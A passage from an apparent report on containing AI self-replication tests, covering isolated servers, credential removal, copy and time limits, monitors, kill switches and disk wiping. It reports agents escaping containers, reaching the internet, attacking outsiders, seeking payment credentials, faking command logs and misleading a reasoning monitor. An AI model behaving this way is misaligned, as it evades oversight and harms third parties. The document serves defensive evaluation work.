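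A replication test needs a graphics processor on both the source and target machines, so dedicated machines are the better choice. The evaluator should assume that the agent will gain full control of both. Cohen followed the same principle with his borrowed Univac, as did Calgary with its locked room, and it applies to AI replication tests almost unchanged.

The evaluator then lists every path in or out:

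- *Between the two servers.* This stays open because the test needs it.
- *To the model.* A third computer, outside the agent's control, exchanges messages with the API and passes the agent's commands to the first server.
- *To software packages.* Staff put these on the servers' disks beforehand. OpenAI's agents got online through a live package server.
- *To tools that the model's provider runs, such as web search.* These stay off. They run on the provider's computers, so a firewall around the servers does not restrict them, and METR treats switching one on as granting network access.

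Someone also has to test the network paths from inside the sandbox. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, Hawk does not yet do this automatically, so METR tells people to read back the settings before a sensitive run. Reading the settings shows only what they permit, so the tester also has to attempt connections to find out what actually gets through. As at Calgary, the tester should be someone who did not build the network.

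Anthropic's rule that the model under test should first try to break out has no equivalent for viruses. Such an attempt can reveal openings that a checklist misses. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes a benchmark of 18 escape scenarios, each in a container inside a hardened virtual machine. While AISI was building the benchmark, one model found a way out of its container that the designers had not intended.

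A speed limit is worth adding to the one link that leaves the laboratory. At one megabit per second, 54 gigabytes of model weights would take five days to leave, while Duff's 331-byte virus would have taken about three milliseconds. Traffic limits like GQ's therefore suit weights unusually well, but they give no protection against the escape of a harness, a password or a note to another agent.

### Barriers that fail together

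If two barriers each fail in one test in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one test in 10,000. But if a single mistake opens both in one test in 200, perhaps because the same password controls them, the chance of a double failure is at least one in 200, or at least 50 times as high. A third barrier with the same password would not lower that minimum.

Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI is designing its two new layers of network isolation so that the agents' programs cannot change either layer. The evaluator can get much of the same protection cheaply by putting a firewall on a separate device with its own password, set up by someone other than the person who configured the servers.

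Calgary's mixture of operating systems would only partly help contain an AI replication test. Two different products are unlikely to share the same flaw, but an agent can learn to use whichever system it reaches.

The one-in-100 figure is also too low if it comes from accidents, because an agent looks for ways around an obstacle. A barrier that rarely fails by chance may fail much more often when an agent spends a day testing it. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

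### Credentials and money

With full control, the agent can read every file on both servers, as Cohen could on the department's computer. Before the run, someone searches the disks for staff passwords, access keys and saved logins, and removes them.

The API key stays on the third computer, as it does in METR's arrangement. Hawk can also give an agent access to a private download without revealing the password, because a program outside the sandbox adds the password to approved requests. Each run should have its own login for any service that remains, since OpenAI's agents first exchanged messages through a login they all shared.

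The agent gets no money and no account through which it could get any. Experience with older replicators provides no guidance on this because none of them could buy anything. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 tried to use payment-processor credentials and to find cryptocurrency when it needed a phone number.

An evaluator who also wants to know whether the model could rent a computer can run a separate component test, in which a simulated hosting company inside the laboratory accepts simulated payments.

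### Limits on copies, time and spending

Copies that double every hour number 256 after an unwatched eight-hour night. Air and colleagues reported that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an hour is the slow end of their range for a successful attempt. But many attempts fail, which makes a large difference:

| Assumption | Growth per hour | Copies after eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy succeeds every 30 minutes | ×4 | 65,536 |
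| Every copy succeeds every hour | ×2 | 256 |
| One attempt an hour, 81% succeed | ×1.81 | about 115 |
| One attempt an hour, 33% succeed | ×1.33 | about 10 |

All four rows assume there are always more machines to take over. In practice, a shortage of suitable hardware would slow the spread well before 65,536 copies. Duff's virus fitted into most program files, but a copy of Qwen3.6-27B needs a large graphics processor, which few servers on the internet have. This limit will weaken as capable models get smaller.

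Shutting down copies one at a time is a poor substitute for a limit on replication. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that a replicator persists when copies appear faster than people remove them. If the copies would double every hour when left alone, responders would have to shut down each one within about 1.4 hours of its start, on average, to keep the number level.

A spending limit also restricts replication less than it seems to. If the number of copies doubles every hour, growth from one copy to 256 uses 255 hours of computing (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128), which would cost $255 to $510 at $1 to $2 an hour. The test would reach a $100 limit in the sixth or seventh hour, with 32 or 64 copies already running.

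The evaluator can best limit replication by providing only one target server. Its 80 gigabytes of processor memory can hold only one full-size copy of Qwen3.6-27B, and the agent cannot change that. Staff end the run as soon as the copy answers its first question. The copy never receives tools, so it cannot make further copies. The test therefore provides no evidence about chains of copies, but the evaluator asked only about replication to a second server.

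Tierra's reaper was a limit of this kind. Limits built into the program itself, as in the PARC and Morris worms, are the wrong model, since an agent may remove them on purpose. A quota stated in the agent's instructions is weaker still. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists disregard for resource quotas among the risks of replicating agents.

A three-hour limit allows three to six replications at the speed Air and colleagues measured. It also gives the model less time to probe its sandbox, which OpenAI's agents were more likely to do the longer they worked. But AISI found that models with a larger reasoning budget broke out of containers more often, so a short run can underestimate a model's ability. The evaluator should report the result as what the model could do in three hours, and extend the time only if runs were still making progress when they ended.

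### How many runs

Twenty full runs are enough for this question. A model with Claude Opus 4's 6% success rate would succeed about once on average, and one with Opus 4.6's 81% rate would succeed about 16 times.

The risk from those runs is harder to estimate. In its July review, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If runs were independent, 50,000 similar runs would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one incident (1 − e<sup>−50,000/47,000</sup>), and 20 runs would have about a one in 2,350 chance.

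But the runs were not independent. All six runs behind the three incidents shared one supplier's misconfiguration, and four involved attacks on the same company. OpenAI has since described an incident of its own at Irregular, also caused by a misconfiguration that gave a model internet access. Agents can also affect one another's runs, as they did through OpenAI's message board.

The danger therefore depends much more on the environment than on the number of runs. At AISI, where the connection was open by design, agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, 20 runs would have an 82% chance of at least one incident. If 50,000 runs shared one environment that had a 5% chance of being open, and no other weakness, the chance of any incident would be at most 5%. But if that environment were open, agents could go out of bounds in about 4,100 runs.

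Later corrections do not make the average more useful. Anthropic's fourth incident came from transcripts outside the 141,006, so it cannot be added to the other three. The wider search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but it included much work unrelated to hacking. Checking the connection before every run would reduce the risk far more than cutting the number of runs from 20 to ten.

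### What the agent is told

An agent may misjudge whether its surroundings are real, which was never a concern with a fixed program. False instructions probably contributed to such misjudgments in Anthropic's incidents, and none of those instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

The evaluator should tell the agent the truth about the test. The instructions name the two servers, state that they are real machines, and order the agent to act on nothing else. They also give it a command for abandoning the task, since one of Anthropic's models attacked outsiders after failing to find a way to stop. Before the first run, a staff member carries out the whole replication by hand to confirm that it is possible.

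Instructions can make a large difference to how a model behaves. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the system prompt (the standing instructions) and harness of its Codex product could reduce its models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That still leaves some attacks, and a new model may respond differently. The closest older practice is Calgary's classes in law and ethics. Calgary also locked the door because classes, like instructions, work only if those who receive the rules choose to follow them.

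### Watching and stopping the run

PARC's overnight failure is reason enough to run the test only while someone is watching. That person needs the authority to stop the test without asking anyone, and orders to stop it when in doubt, which OpenAI's responders lacked in June.

The two-server design makes alarms simple because no legitimate step involves any other address. A single attempt to reach one should end the run at once. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, plus the 30 minutes it allows for notifying staff, is reasonable for a large company with many kinds of work. But a replicator that doubled hourly would double once in that time, and in the five and a half hours OpenAI took in July, it would have grown from one copy to about 45.

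A monitor like PARC's worm watcher would suit an AI replication test if it counted attempted copies as well as successful ones. At least one monitor should check only network traffic and actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning misled a monitor that read it. Hawk also lets a person approve an agent's commands one by one. Approving hundreds of routine commands would make anyone careless, so the evaluator could require approval only for the command that starts the copy. Cohen kept similar control by carrying out each infection by hand.

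The PARC stop signal worked because the running segments obeyed it, so it does not transfer as the main way to stop an agent. The evaluator needs two switches that work without the agent's cooperation:

1. Cancelling the API key stops the model under test, which runs on the developer's computers.
2. Cutting the power to both servers stops the copy, which runs on its own.

Disconnecting the network alone would leave the copy running, as it did with the worms. Hawk offers both a graceful stop and immediate removal. After an alarm, the evaluator should choose immediate removal, since the third computer already holds a record of the agent's commands. A timer should also cut the power unless the person on watch renews it every half hour. Staff rehearse both switches with a copy running before the first run.

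### Wiping and checking

The weights are easy to find during clean-up because they take up 54 gigabytes. Notes, passwords and small programs are much easier to miss, as were the copies of Duff's virus on backups and the keys that OpenAI's agents left in storage.

After each run, staff should erase every disk and reload it from a copy made before the first run, rather than try to clean the servers file by file. They should make no backups after that copy, and should replace every password and key the servers ever held. Reloading test machines this way is an old practice, and it applies fully to AI replication tests.

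The firewall's count of outgoing data is a useful check. If less than a gigabyte left the laboratory, a full set of weights cannot have been sent out. The count is little help in detecting smaller files, so someone also has to examine what was sent.

The transcripts need checking too. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, advises evaluators to search actively for cheating. The reviewer should compare the agent's account with the records on the third computer and the firewall, since some of OpenAI's agents faked records of their commands. The evaluator should also keep a list of every run and its network settings, to avoid missing runs in a later review, as happened in Anthropic's first one.

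### What to publish

The evaluator should publish the success rates, the limits on the run and a description of the containment detailed enough for others to criticise. Rossow and colleagues asked malware researchers for this in 2012, and the accounts of AI replication tests show that the request is still necessary. The paper should also report false alarms and near misses.

A harness tuned to make models better at copying themselves should stay private, as the Toronto team's did, but the scripts for wiping and monitoring can be public. AISI similarly released escape benchmark scenarios based on known kinds of flaw and kept a private set for its own tests. For much the same reason, the MIT team described the Morris worm in detail in 1988 but withheld the reconstructed source code. If the model finds a new weakness in the sandbox, researchers should tell the sandbox's maker before anyone else.

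An evaluator that has an incident should let outsiders investigate it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A small evaluator cannot grant this access when the model belongs to someone else, so it should agree with the developer beforehand on who would have it.

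### What isolation hides

The main objection to a plan like this is that a sealed laboratory makes a model look less capable than it is, because a replicator outside the laboratory could read documentation, search for vulnerable machines and try again elsewhere. AISI left the internet open for this reason.

If a model fails to replicate in the laboratory, the lack of internet access may be the reason, so the evaluator should not present the failure as proof of safety. A success is much stronger evidence of what the model can do, though only against targets as easy as the one provided.

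Staff can supply much of what an agent would get from the internet without connecting it. The Toronto worm still spread when a local server supplied its downloads, and staff can add documentation to such a server. They cannot reproduce the search for vulnerable machines or the identity checks of a real hosting company. The identity checks could be tested separately if a company consents and a person approves each step.

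An open connection can also spoil the measurement, as it did when OpenAI's agents went looking for ways to cheat. In a replication test with full internet access, an agent could rent help or find an easier machine, which would leave the question about the second server unanswered. Realism is a good reason to open a particular path, as GQ's researchers did for malware, but it seldom justifies full access.

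A laboratory test may also reveal little about what an agent would choose to do elsewhere if the agent recognises the simulation, as Anthropic's newer models did. More realism might not fix this, though the test could still measure the agent's abilities well.

### Published guidance from 2025 and 2026

Guidance became stricter between the two years. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) sorted isolation into three kinds: limits on the agent's tools, protection of the host computer, and control of the network. Senior staff and technical leads were to choose a level of isolation for each evaluation according to its risk. At the time, AISI's main concern was that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure.

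The evaluator's plan follows the stricter rules on internet access that Anthropic and AISI adopted in August 2026, but AISI's three categories still help show where the plan is strict. The plan gives the agent powerful tools, lets it take over both hosts, and relies on the network boundary to protect everyone else.

The plan departs from the guidance in two places. Anthropic recommends a hardened sandbox, but the plan uses separate machines because METR's experience suggests that hardening a sandbox is difficult when the agent needs a graphics processor. OpenAI still lets some high-risk work use a service that supplies cached internet pages. The plan includes no such service, because some of OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an earlier version of OpenAI's in May.

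Much of the 2026 guidance is for organisations that run hacking tests thousands of times. They need automatic monitors because nobody could watch every run, and they share servers because dedicated ones would be too expensive. An evaluator with 20 three-hour runs can have a person watch all of them in 60 hours.
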